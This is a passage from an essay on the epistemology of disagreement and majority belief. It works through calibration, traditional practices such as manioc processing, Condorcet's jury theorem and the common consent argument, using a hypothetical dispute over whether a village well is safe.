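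With more cases, calibration becomes a useful test. Dorst imagines that Calvin answers 50 questions with 80% confidence. Before seeing his results, we think the average confidence his evidence supported is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60 to 99. We count him as substantially overconfident if it was below 75. Learning that he got 35 right, instead of the 40 he expected, raises the chance that he was substantially overconfident from 37.5% to 78%.

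Being wrong too often isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. Dorst also describes Georgie, who may have reasoned perfectly well but is wrong about a lot of geography because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook. And if we know that Calvin's questions were tricky enough to make even reasonable answers come out right ten percentage points less often than they should, the same score of 35 out of 50 *lowers* the chance that he was overconfident, to 22%.

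Mistakes can also occur together. In another of Dorst's cases, an urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. Being 60% confident of heads on each toss is reasonable, yet all ten will land the same way. The residents may face a similar problem if they used the same kit on thirty wells in the same rock. The kit could have missed arsenic in many of them, which would be one mistake about the kit rather than many separate failures of judgment.

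The laboratory found that the residents were wrong and also why the kit missed the arsenic. The residents can therefore check what they did instead of guessing from one result whether their reasoning is reliable. If they read the test paper correctly, they should ask whether they trusted the kit too much.

That depends on what they had been told about the kit. Suppose half the wells in the district are unsafe and the kit never raises a false alarm. They could reasonably be 90% confident that a well is safe after a clean reading only if the kit misses about one unsafe well in nine. If it misses four in ten, they should have been about 71% confident. If a leaflet in the box gave the detection limit, their confidence was at fault, and perhaps their method too if they could have sent a sample to the laboratory. If the leaflet was wrong, they are more like Georgie, because they reasoned properly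 from bad information. They still need a better kit and should retest the wells they have already passed.

It would help if the residents had written down how confident they were and why. The forum essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* argues that people who trust their judgment, but are unsure exactly what they thought, should shift their estimate of their earlier view towards what happened. A resident who now recalls having doubts about the kit may be reasoning sensibly and still be wrong about having had them.

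Bronfman notes that it is unfair for critics to tell someone they should have reasoned better when the critics know this only from the outcome and never faced the same test. It would be fairer to say, "I might well have made the same mistake, and the result has shown us both a better way to reason."

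## How people can be reliable without reasoning well

If we give the villagers a 20% chance of having a good method, we assume that such a method could exist, but nobody learns about water by studying spirits.

### Being right as often as someone who reasons better

Philosophers who write about disagreement call people "epistemic peers" if they are about equally good at judging some question. Christensen's *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity* distinguishes rationality peers, who are equally likely to respond reasonably to their evidence, from accuracy peers, who are equally likely to be right.

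Reliability and good reasoning usually go together, but Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes two mathematics students for whom they don't. One solves a certain kind of problem properly, while the other regularly makes two mistakes that cancel out. They may do equally well in exams, which would make them accuracy peers but not rationality peers.

Suppose the second student has to find the distance around a circle 10 centimetres wide. The proper method is to multiply the radius, 5, by 2π. She thinks that the radius is the whole width and that the formula is π times the radius. Her answer is 10π, which is correct, and she will be correct about every other circle too.

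Anyone who needs to know the distance around a circle can safely ask either student. As Christensen remarks, a thermometer doesn't have to be rational for its readings to give us a reason to change our minds about the temperature. Someone who wants the truth needs to know how often a person is right, and the person's reasoning matters only as evidence of that.

Even perfect reasoning doesn't settle how far to trust someone. Christensen imagines two detectives, Bruno and Callie, who have been right equally often in the past when they disagreed. They study the same file, and each becomes confident that a different suspect is guilty. An oracle assures them that both reasoned perfectly, which is possible because people with different starting assumptions can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Bruno still has a reason to doubt his conclusion, since Callie is as likely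 to be right as he is.

A person's reasoning is still a good clue to their reliability when we know little else about them. It becomes less important once we have a long record of their answers to the same sort of question, and important again when the question changes. If someone asks the second student for the area of the circle, she will multiply π by the square of 10 instead of the square of 5, and her answer will be four times too large. We could predict this mistake from her working, but not from her perfect record on circumferences.

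False beliefs could cancel out in the village too. Suppose the villagers believe that spirits make people ill, and that when several people fall ill after drinking from a well, a spirit must have entered it. Both beliefs are false, but together they lead the villagers to avoid wells that have made people ill. The same beliefs would mislead them badly if someone proposed leaving gifts for the spirit to make the water safe.

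### The reasons people give

The villagers may be better judges than they sound, because people are often wrong about why they believe things. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

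In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across several questions, memorising related words raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their answers by working out a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than by reporting the actual cause.

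Critics thought some of these tests were unfair. Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that many of the effects show up only when researchers compare groups of people, which someone who has been in just one group cannot do. Newell and Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have understood their choices well. Someone who looks at the stockings from left to right, and slightly prefers the latest pair whenever it seems no worse than the others, will tend to choose a pair on the right. The position then matters only because it sets the order in which they see the pairs, and "this pair seemed the best" may be an accurate report.

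The experiments also concern small choices. People who can't tell four pairs of stockings apart have no good reason to prefer one pair, so it is not surprising that they invent a reason. We can't infer from this how often people are wrong about why they walk an extra mile for water every morning.

The research gives the residents a reason not to dismiss the villagers just because they talk about a spirit. But the hidden cause may be no better than the stated one. The shoppers said they were judging the quality of the stockings, which would have been a good reason, but the position of the stockings on a table influenced them instead.

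### Practices that nobody fully understands

A hidden cause is more likely to be a good one if people have been trying things for generations and keeping what worked. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's favourite example is manioc (cassava), a root that feeds hundreds of millions of people. Bitter varieties contain substances that release cyanide. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints Henrich's account of how the Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon prepare them. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this.

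Henrich asks what would happen if a Tukanoan mother tried to improve on the procedure. She might reasonably suppose that it is meant to remove the bitter taste, and she would find that boiling alone does this. Boiling also prevents the vomiting and stomach trouble that come soon after a bad meal. Her family would seem well, and she would have more time for her children. Years later they would begin to suffer from chronic cyanide poisoning, which can paralyse the legs, and she would have little reason to connect this with the change in her cooking. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, meaning that the people who follow it can't easily tell what each step is for.

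On his account, nobody had to work out the chemistry, because families with better procedures were healthier and other families copied them. If so, a Tukanoan woman who says "we do it this way because our grandmothers did" is giving a weak reason for an excellent practice.

Hoffman, in *Reason isn't magic*, objects that the story unfairly compares perhaps a day of one person's thought with hundreds of years of trial and error, and that someone picked the example because reason does badly in it. The story also leaves out the time the traditional procedure takes. People who shorten it save many hours, and some of them might accept a risk of illness in exchange.

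These are good objections to trusting tradition over reason in general, but they don't show that a practice can be good only if its users understand it. There is also evidence that the people who eat manioc understand it better than Henrich suggests. *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour*, a report on a 2017 outbreak in Uganda, found that people fell ill a few hours after eating, so the worst mistakes are easy to notice. According to *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*, outbreaks of the leg paralysis in Africa come mainly when hunger or war leads people to cut the processing short. That looks more like desperation than ignorance of what the processing is for. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* reports that the Tukanoans choose to grow the toxic varieties, apparently because they yield more.

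A survey can show better than a single example how often inherited practices work. Henrich cites the biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman, who collected 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world. Many common spices kill bacteria, and the recipes from hot countries, where meat spoils fastest, used more spices and stronger ones. The cooks presumably just liked the taste. But spices also grow more readily in hot places, which could explain part of the pattern without any health benefit.

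### An experiment with a wheel

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested in a laboratory whether people can improve something without understanding it. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by a group of their critics, describes the set-up. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke had a weight that could slide towards or away from the hub, and students arranged the weights to make the wheel as fast as possible. They worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and saw the previous student's last two arrangements and the speeds these produced.

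Across 14 such chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be quicker. The first students in the chains got 4.6 right on average and the last got 4.5, so the students' understanding had not improved even though their wheels had.

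In 14 more chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next person. This didn't make the wheels improve faster. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and they narrowed what people tried. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and whether the wheel is heavier on one side. Students who inherited a theory about one of these factors understood that factor better and the other worse.

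The critics noticed a flaw in the test of understanding. For each pair of wheels, students could answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Anyone who assumed that each answer would be right about equally often would lose marks for a reason unrelated to wheels. The critics built their own wheel, wrote a longer test without that option, and found that understanding did rise along the chains as the wheels got faster.

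That result weakens the original evidence, but it leaves open whether the understanding caused the improvement or only came along with it. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, tested this more directly with 900 new participants. Some worked with a wheel on a screen. Others moved four sliders and received a payment after each attempt, without being told that the payments followed the physics of the wheel. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the payments among the slider settings, so there was no pattern to understand, and the settings next to a good one might be worthless.

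Payments still rose from one person to the next in the third group. With no pattern to understand, people could only have improved by trying settings at random and keeping the best. But people did better when there was a pattern, especially early on, because it helped them choose which settings to try. Seeing an actual wheel gave no further advantage over the sliders.

Makers of real tools seem to rely partly on understanding and partly on custom. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports on a study of the Hadza, who hunt with bows in Tanzania. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked skilled bow-makers how various changes would affect a bow, and compared their answers with engineering tests. The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs in the design but not others, and some of their choices seemed to follow custom. They were not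 blindly copying their ancestors, but they could not have designed the bow from their own knowledge of mechanics.

Conditions in the laboratory were very favourable because everyone received an accurate score straight after each attempt, and a good arrangement stayed good. A hunter also finds out quickly whether an arrow has flown straight. But a family that drinks water with a little arsenic in it may not see the effects for years, and by then they will have changed many other things in their lives.

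### When ignoring a good argument is sensible

People can also be reliable because they refuse to be talked out of what they already believe. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander remembers reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit a theory about planets, and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to the rebuttals. This ended when Alexander read other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted each other, so most had to be false. Alexander decided to accept what professors of archaeology say and to ignore arguments against it, however good they sound.

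It can be reasonable for a beginner not to update on an argument they find convincing, even if an expert should. Suppose a skilled writer can make a case that convinces a beginner 90% of the time, whether or not the conclusion is true. The beginner's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so being convinced is no evidence for the conclusion. An expert might be convinced 90% of the time when the conclusion is true and 30% of the time when it is false. The expert's ratio is then 3, so being convinced is evidence that the conclusion is true.

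Alexander thinks that most people are in the beginner's position on most subjects, and that if they took arguments seriously, swindlers and politicians could talk them into anything. They protect themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird. A villager who has lost money to three plausible strangers has reason to distrust the next one, though an educated person may find it maddening that the villager rejects an argument without being able to say what is wrong with it. The villager also can't tell the three residents from those strangers when the residents arrive with a test kit and an explanation of its chemistry.

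A law student who commented on the essay gave the example of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise people the state considered unfit. Many of the cleverest people of the time found the arguments for such laws convincing. The only judge to dissent was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic whom the student thought wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, and the student suspected that he might just have been lucky. We can't tell whether he was from one case picked because he was right, but it does illustrate how a person might resist a bad argument without being able to answer it.

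The weakness of this defence is that it protects whatever people already believed. Alexander says that in some circles it sounds weird to deny astrology. A village that ignores clever arguments is as likely to keep its false beliefs about wells as its true ones. Distrusting arguments can therefore preserve reliable beliefs, but the village must have got them some other way. Alexander also admits that someone has to take strange ideas seriously, or nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong.

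Levy (2026), in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, would question whether such people are reasoning badly at all. He argues that nearly everyone, including scientists, relies on the word of people they trust, and that this is rational as long as they watch for signs that those people are incompetent or hostile. A villager who believes the elders may be reasoning in the same way as a resident who believes the leaflet that came with the kit. Even so, the villager's beliefs about the water are only as reliable as the elders are.

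### From "it survived" to "it is true"

In the *Pensées*, the notes he left at his death in 1662, Blaise Pascal wrote that ordinary people hold very sound opinions without grasping why they are sound. The half-educated, who see the flaw in a popular belief but look no further, scorn those opinions and are proud of it. For example, ordinary people honour nobles because they think noble birth is a kind of merit, while the half-educated despise nobles because birth is an accident. Pascal thought the people were right to honour nobles, because if rank went to the most deserving, everyone would claim to deserve it and civil war would follow.

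If the water is bad, three residents who dismiss the fear of the well because there are no spirits are half-educated in Pascal's sense. But his example is also a reason for caution, because many countries have stopped giving people power by birth and have not collapsed into wars about merit. An ingenious person can find a hidden purpose for almost any existing custom, and a custom that suits the powerful will have many ingenious defenders.

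People who defend an old belief often say that it would not have lasted if there were nothing in it. Spelled out, the argument needs several premises:

1. The belief affected what people did.
2. Their actions turned out better if the belief was true than if it was false.
3. People noticed how things turned out, or copied those for whom things turned out well.
4. Beliefs that led to bad results died out, and nothing else kept them alive.
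5. The circumstances are still the same.

If all of this holds, a belief's survival is evidence that it is true, because a false belief would probably have disappeared. This evidence is not conclusive, and any of the argument's premises can be false.

A belief can lead to good results without being true. Henrich describes how Naskapi hunters in Labrador chose where to look for caribou by heating a caribou shoulder blade over coals and reading the cracks as a map. He suggests that this worked because the cracks were more or less random. Hunters who keep returning to the place where they last succeeded teach the animals to avoid it, and people are bad at choosing at random without help. If he is right, the practice worked because the cracks were unrelated to where the caribou were, so the hunters' readings were not evidence of the herd's location, however long the custom had lasted.

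Feedback can also be missing, especially under a taboo, because people who never drink from a well can't find out that its water is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year a village has a 10% chance of coming to fear an unsafe well and a 2% chance of coming to fear a safe one, and that it never gives up a fear. After one year, the village is five times as likely to fear the well if it is unsafe. After fifty years, it will fear 99% of unsafe wells but also 64% of safe ones, so the ratio has fallen to about 1.6. Fear of an old well is therefore weaker evidence that the well is unsafe than fear of a new one, because there has been more time for a false alarm. The fear's persistence adds no further evidence, since a false fear would have lasted just as long.

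Testing the fear makes it more informative. Suppose that after those fifty years a drought forces everyone to drink from the feared wells for a summer, and the fear survives at 90% of the unsafe wells and 30% of the safe ones. A fear that survives the drought is three times as strong evidence as before, with a ratio of about 4.7. But a summer is too short to reveal arsenic. The villagers would feel well and be as likely to lose their fear of a poisoned well as of a clean one.

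Beliefs also survive for reasons that have nothing to do with their results. If a child drowns in a well, her parents may find it easier to believe that a spirit took her than that nobody was watching. A village may like to believe that its water is purer than its neighbours', or people may avoid a well to show which side of a family feud they are on.

People may even profess a belief out of loyalty without holding it. Levy describes a study in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and at Donald Trump's. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but a substantial minority of Trump's voters picked the photograph of Trump's crowd as the one with more people. Levy thinks they were showing support for their side. He and his colleagues also made up a theory that the Canadian army was breeding giant, super-intelligent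 raccoons, and asked 1,044 Australians about it. More than half of those who endorsed it also said both that the coronavirus was a myth and that mobile phone networks were spreading it. Few people can have believed all of that, and Levy takes their answers as a sign of insincerity.

The residents can partly check whether the villagers mean what they say by watching how they act. Someone who speaks of the spirit at festivals but sends the children to the well on a hot day isn't much afraid of the water. If people avoid the well and carry water a long way in the heat, even when nobody is looking, they probably mean what they say.

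If the fear did begin with illness and the belief in the spirit came later, it matters which illness it was. Germs can make people sick within days, so a village could easily notice a connection with the well. The residents' kit detects only arsenic, so an old outbreak of stomach illness would be evidence of a danger they had never tested for. It would be weak evidence about arsenic, and perhaps also about germs in the well today if someone had since moved the latrine that caused the outbreak.

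The residents could also ask whether the village has ever stopped fearing a well, and why. If people returned to a well after travellers drank from it for years and stayed healthy, the village's fears respond to what happens to those who drink. If the village has never decided that a spirit had left a well, its belief that this one still has a spirit is little evidence that the water is bad.

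## Why majority agreement can be evidence

If villagers are even slightly more likely to fear a well when its water is bad, one villager's fear is weak evidence that the well is unsafe. But the residents disagree with a whole village, so they also have to work out how the number of villagers who share the fear affects the strength of the evidence.

Textbooks on reasoning usually call it a fallacy to argue that something is true because most people believe it, but some philosophers now think this is too strict. Van Laar, for example, accepts on grounds of probability that an opinion's popularity can be a good reason to hold it.

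### Other people as a source and as a check

One of Kelly's two reasons for taking account of what others believe is that they may have evidence we lack. Someone who thinks the recycling lorry comes tomorrow but sees that all the neighbours have put their bins out today should change their mind, even without asking each neighbour how they know.

If this were the only reason, other people's opinions would become worthless once we had all their evidence, which is roughly what Mill thought. But people also misread evidence. Suppose a resident adds up the village's records of illness and gets 31 cases, while two friends each get 41 from the same records. The friends know nothing about the illness that she doesn't, but she has probably added wrong.

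The villagers never saw the test paper, so they can matter only as a source.

A better-informed person may still need to move their estimate towards those of people who know less. In an example of Kelly's, two people estimate the share of black marbles in an urn. One has watched ten draws and the other six. If the first saw seven black marbles and the second saw two, their estimates are 70% and 33%, but together they have seen nine black marbles in sixteen draws, or 56%. As more people report what they saw in other draws, the first person's ten make up a smaller share of the evidence, even if nobody else has watched as many.

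This works because every draw comes from the same urn. A villager who fears the well because a child drowned there is, in effect, drawing from a different urn.

### What explains the agreement

Ten people do the same difficult sum. Nine of them get 138, and the tenth, who makes fewer mistakes than any of the others, gets something else. Kelly thinks the tenth person should still usually accept that the answer is 138. The nine can be wrong only if they all made mistakes and arrived at the same number, which is far less likely than a single mistake by the tenth.

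An example with invented figures shows that one more colleague can change which answer is more likely to be correct. Suppose she is right 95% of the time, the others are each right 70% of the time, and there are twenty equally tempting wrong answers. If one colleague disagrees with her, her answer is about eight times as likely to be correct as his. If two colleagues agree on a different answer from hers, theirs is nearly six times as likely to be correct.

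A well is either safe or unsafe, so everyone who is wrong about it gives the same wrong answer. If the same people were answering a yes-or-no question, it would take four colleagues to outweigh the best reasoner instead of two. The calculation therefore makes majority agreement look like stronger evidence than it would be in the village.

Kelly concludes from such cases that we can infer that a claim is true from a group's agreement only if its truth is part of the best explanation of that agreement. Matheson, in *The Common Consent Argument*, applies this to the recycling bins. That the lorry is coming is a better explanation than that most of the neighbours have mistaken the day, that a prankster has sent them all a false notice, or that they have so much rubbish that they have talked themselves into expecting the lorry. With the sum, if eight of the nine copied from the ninth, copying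 would explain their agreement better than the truth of their answer would, so the best calculator should keep her own answer.

This test is sensible for accepting a claim outright, but a belief can fail it and still be evidence. Suppose that drownings and feuds lead villages to fear 20% of both safe and unsafe wells, and that illness leads them to fear another 15% of the unsafe ones. Even when a feared well is unsafe, the fear is more likely to come from a drowning or a feud than from illness. But villages fear 35% of unsafe wells and 20% of safe ones, so their fear is evidence that a well is unsafe, with a likelihood ratio of 1.75.

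Kelly also points out that a plausible rival explanation weakens the evidence even if nobody has shown that it is correct. Many people once took the way animals suit their surroundings as strong evidence of a designer. That evidence became weaker as soon as Darwin proposed natural selection, which could also explain the same facts. Similarly, a resident who learns that a child may have drowned in the well should give the fear less weight even before anyone confirms the story.

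Agreement can be evidence even when we don't know how people detected the truth. Nobody has a good account of how people grasp that 2 + 2 = 4, yet its truth is surely part of why they all believe it.

### Belief in God as a test case

Philosophers have applied this reasoning to the common consent argument, according to which God probably exists because so many people believe in God. Plato's *Laws* contains a version, and Mill thought that people relied on no other argument for God more confidently. The argument has since almost disappeared from academic philosophy.

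In *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*, Braddock (2023) estimates that about 90% of people believe in a supreme being who created or governs everything. Matheson argues that God's existence would explain this well, so it is reasonable to believe in God unless there is a better explanation or strong evidence that God does not exist. Kelly considers the more modest claim that widespread belief is significant evidence for God. An atheist could accept that claim and still think the amount of suffering in the world is stronger evidence against God.

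One defence of the argument is that beliefs held by nearly everyone are usually true. Braddock gives the examples that people have hands and that the earth has one moon. Hunt (2022), in *Common Consent Arguments for Belief in God*, adds that only about a quarter of Americans believe in astrology, so most are right about that too. But most of the beliefs on such lists are easy to check, unlike the existence of God. We also draw up the lists, so if we shared a popular mistake, we would count it as another truth.

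The main challenge comes from debunking explanations, which explain a belief without assuming it is true. Freud thought people believe in God because they wish for a protector. Some psychologists argue that people are too quick to see a living agent behind an unexplained event. Because missing a snake can be fatal and mistaking a stick for one does little harm, evolution would have favoured people who saw too many snakes. The same tendency might lead people to see spirits behind storms and illnesses. If people would believe in God for such reasons whether or not God exists, their belief is no evidence either way.

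Braddock replies that debunkers must show that an unreliable process is wholly responsible for the belief, with no contribution from arguments or testimony. That requirement is too strong, because if the process would have made most people believe anyway, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 even if a few good arguments also played a part.

His better reply is that it is hard to show that the process is unreliable without assuming that there is no God, since God might have given people this tendency. But if we have to assume that God exists to trust the process, the agreement it produces adds little support. Matheson also reports the philosopher Jason Marsh's objection that seeing agents everywhere would probably lead people to believe in many local spirits, so it would be a strange way for God to make himself known.

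Whether people are born with the belief also matters. In *On the Nature of the Gods*, one of Cicero's characters argues that belief in the gods is innate and must therefore be true. Kelly thinks innateness would make the agreement less impressive. He compares a world where everyone is born believing in God with one where everyone comes to believe through experience. In the first, evolution might have produced the belief for reasons unrelated to its truth, whereas in the second people at least acquired it in response to the world.

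Critics also object that if God existed, we would expect nearly everyone to believe it. Matheson replies with the example of a man who hires a gardener to clear his weeds and comes home to find only 60% of them gone. The man expected better, but if the gardener hadn't come, he would have expected all the weeds to be there, so the result is still good evidence that the gardener came. Evidence can support a claim even if the claim makes that evidence surprising, as long as the evidence would be even more surprising if the claim were false.

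Perhaps we should listen to experts instead. Most philosophers are atheists, but Braddock cites surveys in which more than 70% of philosophers of religion believe in God. This could be because they know the arguments better, or because people who already believe are more likely to take up the subject.

Kelly thinks the best objection is that believers did not reach their belief independently, but he reaches no firm verdict. The argument also depends on how common belief in God would be if there were no God, which is hard to estimate with only one universe to observe. The residents are in a better position because they can compare wells that villagers fear with wells that villagers don't fear.

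### Whether believing something can create evidence for it

Kelly's example of a shared arithmetic mistake shows that groundless beliefs can be evidence. He admits that this looks like bootstrapping, since it lets people make a claim reasonable by first believing it unreasonably, but he accepts that it can happen.

The result is easier to understand if we multiply likelihood ratios. Suppose a hundred villagers each decide whether a well's water is bad by tossing a coin. Each opinion has a ratio of 1, and so does the product of all hundred, so their agreement is no evidence about the water. If the water slightly affects each villager's opinion, giving it a ratio of 1.1, a hundred independent opinions that agree have a combined ratio of nearly 14,000. This evidence comes from the water's effect on each opinion, which counting the opinions makes visible.

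Bootstrapping becomes a mistake if people count the same opinions twice. If the villagers meet, discover that everyone fears the well, and go home more frightened, their increased confidence may be justified. But if they meet again a week later and treat their stronger fear as a further reason to be afraid, they gain confidence without learning anything more about the water.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

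In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how a majority's reliability depends on the reliability of its members. His theorem, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that there are two possible answers, one of which is correct, and that every voter has the same chance of being right, which is greater than half. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so once we know the correct answer, learning how one person voted does not help us predict how another did. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

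With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or about 17%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 41%. A majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than one voter. With 11 voters the figure is 63%, with 101 it is 84%, and with 1,001 it is 99.9%.

The reason is the same as for a slightly biased coin. If it lands heads 55% of the time, tails can easily win the best of three tosses but will hardly ever win the best of a thousand.

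When voters differ in accuracy, a majority can do worse than the group's best member. Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2019), in *The dark side of the vote*, give the example of a group whose three members are right 90%, 65% and 65% of the time. Its majority is right only 83% of the time.

The result that any large crowd is nearly infallible is also hard to believe. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) traces it to the assumption of independence, which is unrealistic because jurors usually hear the same witnesses.

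The assumption about accuracy can also fail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who are usually right can be usually wrong about a particular kind of case, such as trials in which a lying witness seems honest. The villagers might be right about 55% of wells overall but wrong about most wells with arsenic, because people who drink it can look healthy for years. A bigger village would then be more likely to reach the wrong answer about an arsenic well.

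### Counting the margin

Condorcet's theorem gives the chance, before anyone votes, that a majority will be right. The residents already know how the village divides and want to know how much this should change their minds. List (2004) derives the answer in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*.

Suppose each voter is right with probability *p*. A vote for a claim then has a likelihood ratio of *p*/(1 − *p*), because a voter supports the claim with probability *p* if it is true and 1 − *p* if it is false. A vote against it has the ratio (1 − *p*)/*p*. One vote on each side gives a combined ratio of 1, so they cancel out. After we have cancelled as many pairs as we can, only the winning margin is left. If the majority wins by *m* votes, then

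new odds = old odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*m*

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of votes separating the two sides, not on the size of the group. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. If every juror is right 55% of the time, the unanimous vote, with a margin of 12, multiplies the odds that the majority is right by about 11. The split vote, with a margin of 14, multiplies them by about 17.

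The residents are 90% confident that the well is safe, so they put the odds that it is unsafe at 1 to 9. If each villager is right 52% of the time, each vote for "unsafe" multiplies those odds by 0.52/0.48, or about 1.083. A margin of 28 votes multiplies them by about 9.4, which is just enough to outweigh the residents' confidence. In a village of 200 adults, that is a vote of 114 to 86.

The result changes sharply with the villagers' accuracy. The table shows how the residents' 90% changes when 28 more villagers call the well unsafe than safe.

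| How often each villager is right | Odds that the well is unsafe, multiplied by | Residents' new credence that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 275 | 3% |
| 52% | 9.4 | 49% |
| 51% | 3.1 | 75% |
| 50% | 1 | 90% |
| 49% | 0.33 | 97% |
| 48% | 0.11 | 99% |

The villagers couldn't tell these cases apart by casual observation, because distinguishing someone who is right 52% of the time from someone who is guessing takes about 2,500 separate judgments. The formula shows that a crowd of very weak judges can in principle outweigh a careful person, but it doesn't give them a practical way to find out whether this crowd does.

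The size of the group also matters again when we are uncertain how accurate the voters are, as Romeijn and Atkinson show in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*. A vote of 12 to 0 suggests that the voters are good at the question, while 507 to 493 suggests that they are little better than guessers. If we start by treating every accuracy between 50% and 100% as equally likely, the unanimous vote multiplies the odds that the majority is right by about 8,000, and the narrow one by only about 2. This fits the common-sense view that a unanimous jury is more convincing than an almost evenly divided crowd.

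The margin rule also assumes that people are as good at recognising safe wells as unsafe ones. List shows that if they aren't, the margin alone doesn't determine how strong the evidence is. Suppose a nervous villager calls 90% of unsafe wells unsafe, but also 40% of safe ones. A vote of "unsafe" then has a ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, in favour of the well being unsafe, while a vote of "safe" has a ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6, in favour of it being safe.

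If six of ten such villagers call a well unsafe and four call it safe, their votes raise the odds that it is *safe* about tenfold. This is surprising, because each villager is right more often than not about both kinds of well. But we would expect nine "unsafe" votes if the well were unsafe and four if it were safe, and six is unusually few for an unsafe well. The residents therefore need to know how many "unsafe" votes each kind of well usually gets, as well as whether most villagers voted that way this time.

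### When voters are usually wrong

If independent voters are each right less than half the time, Condorcet's theorem works in reverse, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, a majority of 101 such voters who are each right 45% of the time is right only about 16% of the time. Condorcet knew this, and thought that anyone who does worse than chance must be influenced by some prejudice.

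Morton and colleagues tested the effect on 291 students at the University of Copenhagen. The students answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and most of them voted in groups of five and earned money when the group's majority was right. The researchers deliberately included some questions that mislead most people. On these, majority decisions were less accurate than the average student's own answer. This is expected mathematically, since five people who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

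Some students also learned how popular each answer had been in earlier groups. This helped when most people had been right, but could make things worse when most had been wrong. Other students learned how many people in the earlier groups had been right, but not which answer those people had chosen. Students who heard that most had been wrong should have doubted their own first answer and switched, but the information did little to correct their mistakes.

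In principle, the residents could treat the votes of anti-reliable villagers as evidence for the opposite answer. If the residents knew that villagers were wrong about wells 52% of the time, a margin of 28 votes for "unsafe" would raise their confidence that the well was safe from 90% to 99%. But they would need good evidence that the villagers were wrong that often. The villagers' belief in spirits shows at most that they reason badly about wells, and people who reason badly may simply be guessing.

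Being right less than half the time also matters less when there are more than two possible answers. On the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, contestants stuck on a question with four possible answers could ask the studio audience or phone a knowledgeable friend. Kelly cites figures showing that the audience's most popular answer was right 91% of the time and the friend about 65%. Contestants chose whom to ask, so the audience may have received easier questions.

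An audience could do well even if most of its members don't know the answer. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and ten people out of a hundred know the right one while the rest guess. The guessers spread their votes about evenly over all four answers, while those who know all vote for the right one. The right answer can therefore expect about 32 votes and each wrong one about 22, so the right answer will usually come first although most of the audience is wrong.

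### How many laypeople equal an expert

The same calculation gives the number of ordinary people it should take to outweigh an expert. In *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed to counter an expert opinion?*, Hornikx, Harris and Boekema (2017) asked 146 Dutch people for their own estimates. In one dialogue, a professor of marketing who is right in 80% of cases thinks that closing a street to cars will bring in more shoppers. Local road workers, who are each right in 52.5% of cases, think it won't. Participants had to say how many road workers it would take to outweigh the professor.

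The professor's opinion has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each road worker's has a ratio of about 1.1, so fourteen road workers are enough to match the professor. Across the study, the experts were right between 75% and 99.99% of the time and the laypeople between 51% and 60%. Participants asked for more laypeople when the expert was more accurate and fewer when the laypeople were more accurate, as they should. The formula accounted for 54% of the variation in the average answers, or 91% without the expert who was almost never wrong.

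People found that last expert difficult because they rarely gave a number above 50, while the formula requires about 230 laypeople who are right 51% of the time. The fit for the other experts is impressive, but it mainly shows that people's answers rose and fell with the formula's. The answers could all have been too low and still have fitted well.

The participants also had an easier task than the residents because they knew exactly how accurate everyone was. The predictions assumed that the road workers had formed their opinions independently. Hornikx and colleagues acknowledge that if the laypeople had influenced one another, it would probably take more of them to match the expert.

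### Conclusions that need two premises

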